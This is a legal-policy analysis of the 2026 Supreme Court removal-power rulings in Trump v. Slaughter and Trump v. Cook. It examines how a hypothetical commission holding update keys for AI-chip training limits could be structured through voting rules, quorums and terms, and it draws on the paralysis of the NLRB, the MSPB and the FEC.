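Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025 arguing that these protections were unconstitutional. He has since dismissed dozens of officials who had them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and members of at least eight agencies sued.

Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the labour board, was among the first to be dismissed. A district judge reinstated her, but on 28 March 2025 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the president in her case and another official's, according to Michigan Public's *Appeals court rules Trump can fire board members of independent agencies* (2025). The full appeals court then sided with Wilcox because *Humphrey's* was still the law. In May the Supreme Court granted the government a stay, which suspended the lower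 court's ruling while the case continued. The majority thought the government would probably show that the labour board exercised considerable executive power. It also judged that letting a dismissed officer keep using that power would do more harm than making a wrongly dismissed officer wait. Three justices dissented. The order did not overrule *Humphrey's*, and the majority took care to distinguish the Federal Reserve from other agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*.

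The FTC case was proceeding at the same time. Trump named a new chair on his first day, and the old one resigned, as is customary, which left two Republicans and two Democrats. In March he fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse either of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Bedoya later resigned and dropped out of the case. A district judge ordered Slaughter's reinstatement in July, and in early September the appeals court refused to suspend that order. On 22 September, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended it and took the case without waiting for the appeals court to finish, over a dissent by Justice Elena Kagan.

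On 5 December, three days before the argument, the appeals court upheld the dismissals of Wilcox and of a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, described that decision as offering a possible way for the Supreme Court to uphold Slaughter's dismissal without formally overruling *Humphrey's*, but the justices did not take it.

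Even when removal protection was good law, it worked slowly compared with how quickly chips change. About 15 months passed between Slaughter's dismissal and the final ruling. If she had won, she would have been entitled to her office. But if a chip commissioner had won after the same delay, and each chip rule lasted three months, every rule in force on the day of the dismissal would have expired a year before the ruling, and the president's remaining appointees could have signed five successive replacements.

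### The argument in *Slaughter*, step by step

Roberts wrote the main opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), and Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent, which Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. Sotomayor contests each step of Roberts's argument.

Roberts begins with the fact that Article II vests "the executive Power" in one person. In the 1770s most states had weak governors who could act only with a council's consent, and the framers deliberately rejected that model, partly so that citizens would know whom to blame. Sotomayor accepts that there is one president but denies that he must therefore be able to dismiss everyone below him. She cites Alexander Hamilton, who championed a single executive but also wrote in *The Federalist* No. 77 that the Senate's consent would be needed to "displace" officers. Roberts replies that "displace" may have meant "replace",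 and that by 1793 Hamilton plainly regarded removal as part of the president's power.

Roberts argues that the president needs assistants because one man cannot run a government, and that the power they use is always the president's. Sotomayor points out that their offices exist only because Congress creates them. The president cannot appoint senior officers without the Senate, so she sees no reason to assume that the Constitution silently gave him an unlimited power to remove them. In her reading, his duty to "take Care" that the laws are carried out gives him no additional power.

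The argument depends most on the third step. Roberts argues that if the assistants use the president's power, the president must be able to dismiss them at will, since otherwise they could use it against his wishes. He adds that people in the 1780s understood removal to be part of executive power. Sotomayor answers that Parliament often limited the English Crown's ability to dismiss even high officers, and that states with similar constitutional language limited their governors' power too. She concludes that the majority has given the president a power that the king did not have. Roberts does not directly answer the point about Parliament, which leaves this step less secure than his opinion's confident tone suggests.

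Roberts relies instead on the First Congress. In 1789 the House debated how the government could remove its new Secretary of Foreign Affairs. It struck out a clause saying the president could remove him, because the clause might imply that Congress had granted that power. The final text assumed that the president already had it. Roberts infers that the Constitution gives the president the removal power, and that Congress can no more limit it than it can limit pardons or vetoes. According to Sotomayor, the House was arguing about whether the *Senate* had to agree to dismissals, and nobody voted on whether Congress could restrict the reasons for them. Roberts considers the two questions "one and the same", but Sotomayor cites scholars on both sides of the wider debate who share her reading.

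Roberts and Sotomayor also disagree about a commission that Congress created in 1790 to manage the national debt. Its five members included the vice president and the chief justice, whom the president could not fire from those offices. Roberts thinks the president could still have removed them from the commission. Sotomayor observes that no president ever did, and that a president who removed the chief justice would have had no other chief justice to put in the seat.

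Later practice supports her, since Congress had been creating protected commissions for 140 years and more than a dozen presidents had gone along with it. Roberts answers that widespread use cannot make an unconstitutional arrangement lawful. He cites *INS v. Chadha* (1983), in which the Court struck down the legislative veto even though Congress had by then adopted it nearly 300 times.

The last step is to decide whether the FTC uses executive power. Roberts lists three of its activities: writing rules with the force of law, investigating companies and deciding cases against them in-house, and suing in federal court. He then states the principle that matters most for a chip commission, which is that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" an instruction from Congress against private parties. Sotomayor replies that the FTC could already investigate, make rules and bring enforcement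 actions in 1935. If Congress has since given it too much power, she would strike out the excess powers and keep the removal protection.

Roberts concluded that little remained of *Humphrey's* and overruled what was left. Only agencies that exercise no executive power can still rely on it. Sotomayor saw this as a bait and switch, because Congress had given agencies large powers for 90 years in reliance on the Court's repeated assurances that they could be independent.

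### Gorsuch's warning about powers already given away

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority and wrote separately to argue that Congress might never have given independent agencies the power to make rules and judge disputes, as well as enforce the law, had it known that presidents would come to control them. The president now inherits all these powers, and Congress can hardly take them back, because he would veto the attempt and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses, rather than a simple majority, to override him.

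This is a reason for Congress to be careful when it first grants authority to update chip rules. If Congress created that authority by an ordinary vote and later disliked how a president used it, 34 senators could block a change to the law by sustaining his veto.

Gorsuch wants the courts to shrink these powers. They could enforce the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its power to make law, and the major questions doctrine, which requires clear wording from Congress before an agency claims an extraordinary power. A statute that required a chip commission to issue whatever rules safety demanded would be vulnerable under both. A statute that set a training limit and let whoever signs the rules adjust it within a stated range would be much safer. However, no other justice joined his opinion, and in 2025 the Court rejected a nondelegation challenge to a large federal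 subsidy programme for telephone and internet service. A president who wanted to control the rules could not count on judges to uphold a vague grant of power, though for now they probably would.

### A chip commission under the ruling

Suppose the hypothetical chip commission had the FTC's old removal clause, and the three commissioners the president fired over the training cap sued to get their jobs back.

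They would very likely lose. The cap binds companies that own chips, so the commission is making rules for private parties. When it refuses to renew the rules on one company's machines, it is also enforcing the law against a particular party. The FTC can order a company to comply before any court has looked at the case, and Roberts counted that as executive too. A chip stops the forbidden work whether or not its owner obeys, which makes the commission look more executive than the FTC.

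The commission would survive the lawsuit, because when the Court finds a removal clause invalid, it usually cuts out that clause and keeps the rest of the statute. Roberts indicated in a footnote that he saw no reason to change this practice. So Congress could try to create an independent keyholder and end up with a powerful one that the president controls. It could try to prevent this by ending the commission's authority if a court strikes down the removal protection. But the chips would then have no lawful signer when their rules expired, and a president who wanted that result could get it by dismissing a commissioner and winning in court.

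The commissioners' lawyers would probably fail if they argued that their clients did not exercise executive power because chip rules are technical and engineers decide what a chip can safely run. The FTC's founders made the same claim for their agency, and the Court called it a body of experts in 1935, but it still lost its protection in 2026. Whoever sets a cap on training runs also decides how much risk is worth accepting in return for better models, and Gorsuch remarked that experts who make policy nearly always have to trade one value against another. A body that only tested chips and reported to Congress might well keep its protection, because Roberts left room for agencies that gather information to help Congress, but it could not keep that protection if it also issued the rules.

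A second argument is that the commission would only check the file and apply the key, while Congress or a department would write the rules. But a minor task does not by itself protect an official from removal, as the case of Portland's postmaster shows. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Court considered an official who calculated automatic budget cuts under a formula in a statute. Defenders of the law called his work mechanical, but the Court held that interpreting a statute to carry it out is the essence of executing the law. It is also hard in practice to decide when the signer may refuse. If he may refuse a rule because he thinks it unwise, he is making policy, and if he must sign whatever arrives, he is no check on anybody. The strongest argument is for a signer who may refuse only when the paperwork shows that no lawful decision was made. He would have little discretion, but enough to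 stop a technician from signing an unauthorised update on a president's orders.

The commissioners might also say that they serve a treaty. If the United States had promised other countries to enforce common chip rules, its keyholder would arguably owe loyalty to the agreement and not to the president. This argument could easily backfire, because a treaty that binds companies at home does so as American law, and carrying out American law is the president's job. His constitutional claims are also strongest in foreign affairs. Even Sotomayor wrote that courts could intervene if Congress kept him from performing his own functions in war or diplomacy. The treaty also could not promise a protection that the Constitution forbids. A plurality of the Court wrote in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no international agreement can free the government from constitutional limits. A treaty can add foreign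 signers whom the president cannot dismiss, but they would not protect the American signer from dismissal.

A tribunal that only heard complaints from chip owners whose renewals had lapsed would have a better chance of keeping removal protection. Roberts expressly left open whether Congress may protect members of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, from removal. But he also treated in-house rulings by agencies as executive, and Sotomayor could not see how to reconcile the two positions. The appeals court in Washington had already included the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mostly decides cases, among the agencies whose members a president can dismiss. Even if the tribunal could order the commission to renew a company's rules, it would still depend on whoever held the key needed for the renewal.

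### To whom should the official answer?

Roberts also defends at-will dismissal with an argument about accountability that does not depend on eighteenth-century history. He argues that people know whom to thank or punish when officials answer to a president who answers to voters, and that the public has little means of correcting an official nobody can dismiss. In *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, written for a legal group that welcomed the ruling, Caruso (2026) describes the old FTC commissioners as officials who could set policy and bring cases affecting millions of people with no meaningful check on their power.

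The argument is stronger for chip rules than for most regulation. Five unelected commissioners with the update key could slow an industry or lock machines that hospitals and banks depend on. They might refuse to sign an urgent repair out of stubbornness, or favour a company that once employed them. Voters could elect a president who had promised to change the rules and then watch the commission ignore him for years. The precedent named after Humphrey protected him from removal on the grounds of expertise, but Gorsuch recounts that he got his post largely through party loyalty after losing a Senate race, and that he had close ties to timber companies the FTC had investigated.

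Long before she joined the Court, Kagan wrote that insulating an agency from the president tends to strengthen Congress's hold on it, and Roberts quoted her on this point. Chip companies' lobbyists know how to work with congressional committees, so making the agency independent could give those companies more influence over the chip rules.

Still, presidents had some control over the FTC despite for-cause protection. They could remove a commissioner for neglecting her work or taking bribes, they usually chose the chair, and they filled seats as terms ended. The FTC's priorities shifted noticeably from one administration to the next. The protection was for commissioners who did their jobs competently but disagreed with the president, and whether that is a defect depends on what they refuse to do.

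The reply to the accountability argument is that an official whom the president can dismiss at will answers to him, and he may want something the law forbids. He can fire a signer for incompetence, but also for refusing to sign an illegal exemption. Justice Joseph Story feared in 1833 that an unchecked removal power could turn officials into "mere tools and creatures of the president". In *Slaughter*, the president gave his own priorities as the reason for the dismissals.

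Gorsuch gave a recent example of how a regulator can use its power over companies. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission objected to a comedian's remarks on television and said broadcasters could act or face more work from his agency, the easy way or the hard way. Gorsuch then asked whether a business out of favour with the White House could survive pressure from several agencies at once. An update key could make such pressure quieter, because the agency holding it could withhold a renewal without prosecuting or publicly threatening the company.

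The accountability argument works well when a president changes policy openly. If he raises the cap on training runs and an accident follows, voters can hold him responsible. The argument is weaker against executive capture, because voters cannot judge a president for an exemption he secretly signs for his own project, and a president in his second term will not face them again. Roberts points out that the president is not all-powerful and cites cases in which the Court ruled against one, such as *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which blocked Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills. But nobody can bring such a lawsuit without knowing what the president has done.

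Removal protection would not have stopped a commission from misusing the key on its own initiative. The risk of abuse by either a president or a commission shrinks if the statute and the chips leave the signer less to decide, no matter who can fire him.

### What the Court left open

The majority did not define the outer limit of executive power because it thought the FTC was nowhere near that limit. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the opinion except that part. The Federal Reserve kept its removal protection in *Trump v. Cook* because of its unusual history. The Congressional Research Service describes the removal clauses of most other commissions as now being on precarious legal footing, and the president can probably fire their members without cause.

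For a chip agency, the more useful open question is whether Congress can still protect *inferior officers* from removal. These officers have some legal authority of their own but work under a more senior official. The head of a commission's signing office might be one. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Court let Congress protect inferior officers appointed by the head of a department, and *Morrison* also upheld protection for an inferior officer in 1988. Slaughter's case did not involve inferior officers, but Roberts quoted James Madison's "chain of dependence", which runs from the president down to the lowest officers, and a single protected official would break that chain.

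A district judge has since ruled that the protection survives. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, reported on 30 July that this was the first decision on the question after *Slaughter*. A ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court may eventually disagree. If it does not, Congress could make the head of the signing office removable only for cause and give that person a legal duty to refuse any file without a lawful vote behind it. *Free Enterprise Fund* might be less of an obstacle than before, because the fault in that case was having two layers of protection, and after *Slaughter* the commissioners above the signing office would have no protection.

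The signer's protection would do little against a president who had already replaced the commissioners. The new commission could lawfully vote for the rule he wanted, and the signer would have to sign it or give the commission cause for dismissal. The protection would help only if the president tried to skip the vote. That is worth having, because a vote leaves a record that Congress, the press and the courts can use to find out what the chips are enforcing.

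Below the officers are ordinary civil servants, such as the technicians who run the signing machines. Federal law protects most of them against arbitrary dismissal. At the argument in *Slaughter*, the government's lawyers conceded that their reasoning extended to inferior officers, and they did not rule out extending it to career staff. Democracy Docket's *Court ‘Paves Way to Autocracy’ by Upholding Trump’s Independent Agency Firings* reports that Judge Florence Pan, dissenting from the December 2025 appeals ruling, had predicted that the government's theory would end removal protection for every executive branch employee. After the Supreme Court ruled, Gillian Metzger, an administrative law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees.

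A president may be able to fire the technicians without another court ruling. The civil service laws do not protect employees in posts that involve confidential policy work, and the president has some freedom to decide which posts those are. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 regulation moved tens of thousands more positions into that category, in independent agencies as well as departments. An administration could argue that deciding whether to sign a chip rule is policy work, even if running a signing machine does not sound like it.

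## A chip commission with voting rules in place of removal protection

After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot stop a president from dismissing a chip commission's members, but it can still decide how many of them must agree before the commission issues a rule. On 2 July 2026, three days after the ruling, the Congressional Research Service described the tools Congress still has. Congress can require Senate confirmation of nominees, set a quorum (the number of members who must be present before a body can act), require a supermajority, or prescribe procedures an agency must follow. If no party may hold more than a bare majority of the seats, a supermajority rule means the president's party needs at least one vote from outside the party. The Service warned that such rules could leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

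Congress created a commission with similar voting rules in the 1970s. The Federal Election Commission, which polices campaign money, has six seats, at most three of them for any one party, and needs four votes to bring an enforcement case or interpret the law. Its statute never gave the commissioners removal protection. According to Executive Functions' *The Federal Election Commission After Slaughter*, presidents instead followed a convention of consulting the other party's leaders in Congress and filling that party's seats from a list those leaders supplied. The convention had been weakening for years, and in early 2025 Donald Trump became the first president to fire a commissioner from the other party.

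Some proposals for a federal AI regulator would not create a commission. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would put a testing programme for advanced AI in the Department of Energy, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will.

### Five members and four votes

The hypothetical chip commission has five members, which *Statutory Characteristics and Current Configurations of Independent Commissions* (2023) found to be the most common size. Suppose no more than three members may come from one party, and signing a rule takes four votes. The president wants to lift the cap on training runs for a project of his own. The three members from his party agree, but the two from the other party refuse, so he dismisses them.

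The three remaining members cannot cast the four votes an exemption requires, so the president has removed his opponents without getting his exemption. What happens next depends on the old rule's status under the statute and on how the chips handle it.

| Decision | With five members | With the three who remain |
|---|---|---|
| New rule, four votes needed | Two refusals block it | Nobody can pass it |
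| Renewal of the old rule, four votes needed | Two refusals block it | Nobody can pass it, and the rule expires |
| Renewal of the old rule, three votes needed | Three refusals block it | One refusal blocks it |
| Old rule continues until replaced | No vote needed | No vote needed |

If the old rule continues until the commission replaces it, the president cannot remove the cap by dismissing members. It stays on every chip, including his. But the same freeze would help a president who liked the existing rules. If the commission were about to tighten the cap after an accident, he could dismiss two members to prevent it. Nobody could fix a loophole in the firmware during the freeze either, so owners who found one could keep using it.

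If rules expire after three months and renewal also takes four votes, the dismissals would leave the commission unable to renew the current rule until new members are confirmed. If it last renewed the rule two months before the dismissals, chips without a baseline ruleset could lock within a month. Only the president can nominate replacements, so chip owners would press the Senate to confirm whomever he chose, and those members could then vote for his exemption. If the chips revert to a permissive baseline when the rule expires, he might not need to nominate anyone.

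Letting three members renew a rule keeps the chips running only as long as all three agree. They belong to the president's party, and he can dismiss any of them. He now needs only one member to refuse renewal to shut the chips down, instead of the three he would have needed before the dismissals.

Congress could weaken this threat by making renewal automatic. The chips would still need a new signature every three months, so owners could not ignore updates, but the statute would require the signing office to renew the current rule unless four commissioners had voted to change it. A president could still order the office not to sign, but he would clearly be ordering it to break the law. A generous baseline would also limit the damage, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that it could apply only to chips that run finished models, not to those used to develop AI.

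### One more vote

The president can also break the deadlock by filling a seat. His party already has three votes, so he needs only one compliant new member, whom a simple majority of the Senate can confirm. The party limit stops him from nominating a fourth member of his own party, but it does not reserve the seat for the opposition.

The limit demands little, as Joseph Kelliher, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, explains in Notice & Comment's *Implications of Trump v. Slaughter for the Integrity of Future Federal Commission Decisionmaking*. A president may nominate independents, members of minor parties, or even a lifelong member of his own party who has recently left it, because only party membership at the time of nomination counts. He may also leave the seats empty, which is simpler at many agencies. In March 2025, a reporter asked the White House press secretary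 whether Trump would appoint Democrats to such bodies, and she answered "No", The Washington Times (2025) reported.

Partnership for Public Service's *Dismantling Independence* reports that 23 of 33 full-time boards and commissions have some kind of party-balance rule. Nearly 40 per cent of the boards with such a rule have no Democratic members. The Federal Communications Commission still has one Democrat. In November 2026, when a Senate committee approved a third Republican for the commission, the committee's Democrats boycotted the meeting because the president had not nominated a Democrat alongside her. The chairman, Ted Cruz, correctly replied that the law only stops one party from holding more than three seats and does not require nominations in pairs (TV Technology, *Senate Commerce Committee Approves Thumann Severs for FCC Commissioner*).

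A president might not need to dismiss both dissenters. If he fires one, four members remain and all four must agree. The last opposition commissioner then formally has a veto, but she has just seen her colleague fired. Kelliher expects presidents to keep just enough opponents on commissions with a fixed quorum to let the agency work, and to rely on the threat of removal to make them accommodating. A supermajority rule depends on the extra vote coming from someone who can safely say no, which was more plausible when the law protected commissioners' jobs.

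### Whether the voting rules would survive in court

*Slaughter* did not strike down any party-balance rule, but the Court declined to treat agencies differently for having members balanced between the parties. Kelliher thinks the ruling opens the way to challenges against balance rules, required qualifications and fixed quorums. Challengers would argue that each of these limits the president's power to choose officials or to see that the laws are carried out.

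Bernard Sharfman and Nick Morgan have argued that the party-balance rule for the Securities and Exchange Commission is very likely to conflict with the Court's current thinking. A reply on Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, objects that they treat the power to remove and the power to appoint as the same. The Constitution's text supports the reply, since Article II expressly gives the Senate a part in appointments and doesn't mention dismissals. But the Senate's part is to accept or reject a person the president has picked. A party-balance statute goes further, because it rules out most of one party before the president has picked anyone. Party-balance rules are still law, but it would be unwise to make a chip commission depend on them.

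These rules are also hard to enforce. A dismissed commissioner can sue because she has lost her job. But if the president appointed a fourth member of his own party and the Senate consented, a court would hear a challenge only from someone who could show a personal injury, which another Notice & Comment post calls a formidable hurdle. A chip owner who had to obey a rule that passed on the fourth member's vote might be able to show such an injury.

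The wording of a quorum rule can matter as much as its validity. Some statutes set a number, such as three members out of five. Others require a majority of the members in office, so one remaining member is enough for a quorum. Kelliher cites the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which has five seats but has run with a single member for more than a year. A chip statute should therefore require four votes, not four-fifths of the commissioners. If a court struck out a fixed number, Kelliher expects the older common-law rule to replace it, which also requires a majority of those in office. The president could then dismiss all but one loyal commissioner and let him sign alone.

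Procedures are safer, because the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general rules for how agencies do their work. Congress could make the commission publish each draft rule, wait 30 days and give its reasons before signing. Four compliant members could still pass an exemption for the president's project, but only in public, and they would have to defend it before a judge. But the 30-day wait would take up a third of a rule's three-month lifetime, and urgent security repairs would need an exception that a president could stretch to cover other things.

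### Acting members

When the head of a department leaves, the Vacancies Act usually lets an acting official do the job until the Senate confirms a successor. But the Government Accountability Office's *FAQs on the Vacancies Act* says that the Act expressly excludes members of multi-member boards that govern independent establishments. The Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Vacancies at the Merit Systems Protection Board* reached the same view about that board. Unless Congress wrote an exception into the chip statute, the president would have no statutory power to put temporary members in the two empty seats.

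The Trump administration has claimed that a president can name temporary officials without a statute authorizing it. Lawfare describes lawsuits by two officials, Aviel and Brehm, that raise the question whether Article II itself lets him do so outside the Act, even on boards whose seats he has emptied. If courts accepted that claim, the president could get around the four-vote rule in about a day by dismissing two commissioners and naming two acting members to give him four votes.

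Congress could guard against this by putting the voting rule into the chips as well as the statute. Each commissioner would have her own update key, and a chip would accept a new rule only if it was signed with four of the five keys. Chips would reject an acting member's signature until an update added his key, and that update would also need four valid signatures. The three remaining commissioners could not approve it unless one of the dismissed members also signed or handed over her key.

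That would stop a president who wanted to act quickly. It would also block a successor whom the Senate had properly confirmed, and it would leave two private citizens with a veto over every AI chip in the scheme. A court would almost certainly order them to hand over their keys, but with a three-month lifetime, the chips might lock before it ruled.

### Three boards that stopped

Several federal boards have lost their quorums since January 2025 because of dismissals and resignations. Three of them, which handle labour disputes, federal employees' appeals and campaign finance, went without a quorum for longer than the hypothetical chips could run without a renewal.

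The National Labor Relations Board has five seats and needs a quorum of three members to decide cases. It lost its quorum when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025 and, apart from a few weeks when court orders reinstated her, went without one until two new members were sworn in on 7 January 2026 (NLRB, *James Murphy and Scott Mayer Sworn in as Board Members*, 2026). This helped employers who wanted delay, because a company that lost before a lower official could appeal to a board that was unable to hear the case. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, cites a count of at least 50 union election results that employers had appealed since the dismissal. Some employers also argued that regional officials had no authority to certify a union's victory while the board lacked a quorum.

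Work below the board continued. Trump's acting general counsel, the board's chief prosecutor, kept closing cases, and by August 2025 the agency had closed about 1,600 more than by the same point in 2024. So an agency can keep working while its commission is paralysed. If that happened to a chip commission and the president had chosen the head of its signing office, that person would still be at work, with only the president above them.

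The stoppage also held back the president's own side. Fox Rothschild's *The ‘Lost Year’ at the NLRB* (2025) points out that the precedents of the Biden years, many of them favourable to unions, stayed in force throughout 2025 because nobody could overrule them. They remained in force when the quorum returned, because the board by custom overrules a precedent only with three votes and it had just two Republicans. Those two respected the custom and used footnotes to list decisions they hoped to revisit. The Senate confirmed a third Republican on 7 August 2026, and Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026), dated 19 November, reports that the board then needed only suitable cases to overrule the precedents. The three-vote custom has no legal force, but it had protected the old rules for seven months after the quorum returned, until the third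 Republican was confirmed.

The president benefited more directly when the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, lost its quorum. The board needs two of its three members for a quorum. Government Executive's *Federal employee appeals board gets quorum after Senate confirms new member* (2025) reports that it fell short in the spring of 2025, after the Supreme Court let the dismissal of board member Cathy Harris stand for the time being. The Senate restored the quorum about six months later, on 7 October. While the board lacked a quorum, the administration was dismissing federal workers in large numbers, and by late May the board had received 11,166 appeals, twice its usual load for a full year.

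Meanwhile, government lawyers told the courts that these workers had to take their complaints to the board first. Bloomberg Government's *Restored Federal Worker Board to Become Center of Layoff Fights* (2025) quotes an employment lawyer saying that, since nobody could get a final decision, "the administration could do what it wanted to do". One federal judge agreed with the government and dismissed a union's lawsuit. An appeals court was more doubtful, and told a lower court to consider whether the system had broken down enough that workers could sue directly. A chip statute that sent owners' complaints to the commission before any court would create the same problem, and an owner whose machines had locked could not wait six months. Congress could avoid this by letting owners go straight to court whenever the commission lacked a quorum.

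The FEC's stoppage is the longest of the three. One Republican commissioner resigned in January 2025 to work for the vice president, Trump removed the Democrat Ellen Weintraub soon afterwards, and a second Republican resigned by the end of April, leaving three members when the law requires four for a quorum. A third Republican left in October. Trump named two replacements in February 2026, but the Senate committee did not approve them until 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). By then the commission had lacked a quorum for 19 months, long enough for six successive three-month rules to expire. The president's party controlled the Senate throughout, so even a friendly Senate can be very slow to fill seats when the delay harms nobody influential.

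CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reports that the FEC closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties in the year before it stopped enforcing the law, and has done neither since. Its backlog doubled in a year to 307 cases. When two members of Congress asked the FEC to help keep AI chatbots from misinforming voters, one of the remaining commissioners replied that it could not proceed. The delay has benefited people in both parties who have complaints pending against them. One complaint alleges that Trump illegally controls a large political fund that supports him, which the fund denies. Nearly a third of the backlog is approaching a five-year legal deadline, after which some of the accused can no longer be penalized.

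Experienced staff have also left the FEC. The same loss would be serious at a chip commission, because a new majority could vote for a repair but have nobody left to write or test it. Unlike campaign law, though, which does little when nobody enforces it, a chip would keep applying its last rule until that rule expired, even if the commission had stopped working and had no officials.

### When the locks protect the wrong people

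A high voting threshold protects whatever is already in place. Suppose the president did find his fourth vote, and the commission granted his project an exemption that lasts until the commission replaces it. His successor can dismiss all the commissioners on her first day, which she could not have done before *Slaughter*. But she then needs four new members to repeal the exemption, and a Senate controlled by her predecessor's party can refuse to confirm them.

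Kelliher describes how an outgoing president could make this worse by dismissing every commissioner from the other party just before he leaves. The new president would then have to let the outgoing president's loyalists run the agency or dismiss them and leave it without a quorum. The FEC may also get new members just before power changes hands, since the committee sent the two Republican nominees to the full Senate a few weeks before Democrats take control of it. If the Senate confirms them, the FEC will have two members from each party and will still need four votes, so any one member will be able to block a decision.

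Hungary shows what can happen when a supermajority rule also covers appointments to long terms. A 2010 law gave its Media Council, which supervises broadcasters, five members with nine-year terms, elected by a two-thirds vote of parliament. A committee of the parliamentary parties nominated them, with votes weighted by the size of each party. Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally already had two-thirds of the seats, so they could choose all five members without the opposition, although the rules appeared to require broad agreement. In 2020 the council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, which went off the air the following February.

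Hungarians elect a parliament every four years, so a council member's nine-year term can outlast two elections. The two-thirds rule for choosing members was meant to make Fidesz share the council, but it also means that a later government with an ordinary majority needs votes from outside its own ranks to choose new ones. A government with two-thirds of the seats can rewrite the law, but it can then fill the council with its own people, as Fidesz did.

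A chip statute could avoid some of this by keeping ordinary limits in force until four members voted to change them, while making any exemption for a named company or project expire after a year. The general rule would then apply to those chips again. A captured commission could still grant favours, but they would expire even if later commissioners never had the four votes to repeal them.

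## The Federal Reserve, the one exception so far

The Supreme Court kept removal protection for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, on the same day it ended that protection at the FTC. Lisa Cook, a member of the Fed's governing board, was still in office in mid-November 2026, nearly 15 months after Donald Trump tried to fire her. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Fed as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*.

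Congress could try to apply the exception to chip rules by creating a chip authority with the Fed's structure or by giving the update key to the Fed itself. Whether either plan would work depends on why the Court made the exception.

### Seven seats and 14-year terms

The Fed consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and 12 regional Reserve Banks, each owned by commercial banks in its region. The president appoints the seven governors with the Senate's consent. The governors and the heads of the regional banks sit on the committee that sets interest rates, but only five of the heads vote at a time. Each regional bank's directors choose its head, subject to the governors' approval, so the president appoints only seven of the committee's 12 voters.

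A Fed governor serves for 14 years, with one term ending every two years, and the president may remove her only "for cause". The Fed also earns interest on the bonds it holds and sets its own budget, so Congress cannot pressure it by withholding money. The chair is less insulated than the other governors, because the term as chair lasts only four years and each president can normally choose a chair.

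Long terms on a large board slow a president's efforts to fill it with his own appointees, even if he can rely on the Senate to confirm them. One Fed term ends in January of each even-numbered year, so two seats open during each four-year presidential term. At a five-member commission with seven-year terms, which was the FTC's design, an average of 2.86 terms end every four years. If those terms are evenly spaced, a president usually fills three seats and occasionally two.

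| | Federal Reserve Board | Five members, seven-year terms |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between expiring terms | 2 years | 1.4 years |
| Seats that open in four years | 2 of 7 | 2 or 3 of 5 |
| Seats needed for a majority | 4 | 3 |
| Time until that many have opened | about 7 years | 2.8 to 4.2 years |

A president can therefore usually get a majority on the commission within one term without firing anybody, but at the Fed he would have to wait until the last year of a second term.

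These figures assume that nobody leaves early, and governors often do. Adriana Kugler resigned in August 2025, and Trump gave her seat to Stephen Miran, his chief economic adviser. Two governors Trump had appointed in his first term were still on the Board, so filling Cook's seat would have given him a fourth appointee out of seven.

### The letter to Lisa Cook

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. Trump posted a demand for her resignation less than half an hour later, as Chief Justice John Roberts recounts in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). On 25 August Trump sent her a letter dismissing her. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111-year history.

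The accusation concerned two loans from 2021, the year before Cook joined the Board. She borrowed $203,000 for a property in Michigan and, two weeks later, $540,000 for one in Georgia. Pulte alleged that she had promised to use each as her main home for the following year. Lenders often charge less for a main home. In his letter, Trump called the alleged conduct deceitful and potentially criminal, and at the least gross negligence that cast doubt on her fitness to regulate banks. Cook denies wrongdoing. Her lawyers point to reports that she had described the Georgia property as a vacation home when she applied for the loan, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026).

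Cook sued, and on 9 September a district judge ordered the Fed to let her keep working while the case continued. An appeals court refused to suspend the order. The Supreme Court heard argument in January 2026, and on 29 June it also refused, by five votes to four. It formally decided only that the order should stay in force during the lawsuit, but Roberts also settled much of the law on dismissing governors.

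### What the president must now do to fire a governor

The government argued that courts could not review the president's reasons, that almost any reason was good enough, and that a judge could not keep a dismissed governor in office during a lawsuit. Roberts rejected all three because he thought accepting any one of them would in effect let the president dismiss governors at will.

Roberts agreed that only the president can decide to remove a governor, unless Congress impeaches her. But the statute allows removal only for cause, and judges interpret statutes. The government had already conceded that a court could step in if the president gave no reason. Roberts replied that a court can't tell whether a president has given a cause without first deciding what counts as one.

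The government defined cause as any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence, though not a mere disagreement over policy. Cook would have limited it to inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance and ineligibility for the office. Roberts found the government's definition too lenient and Cook's too strict. He wrote that the Fed's history and role called for a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The main question is whether the reason shows that the governor is unfit for the post or only that the president would like someone more agreeable. If any misstep were enough to remove a governor, she might take that into account when she voted.

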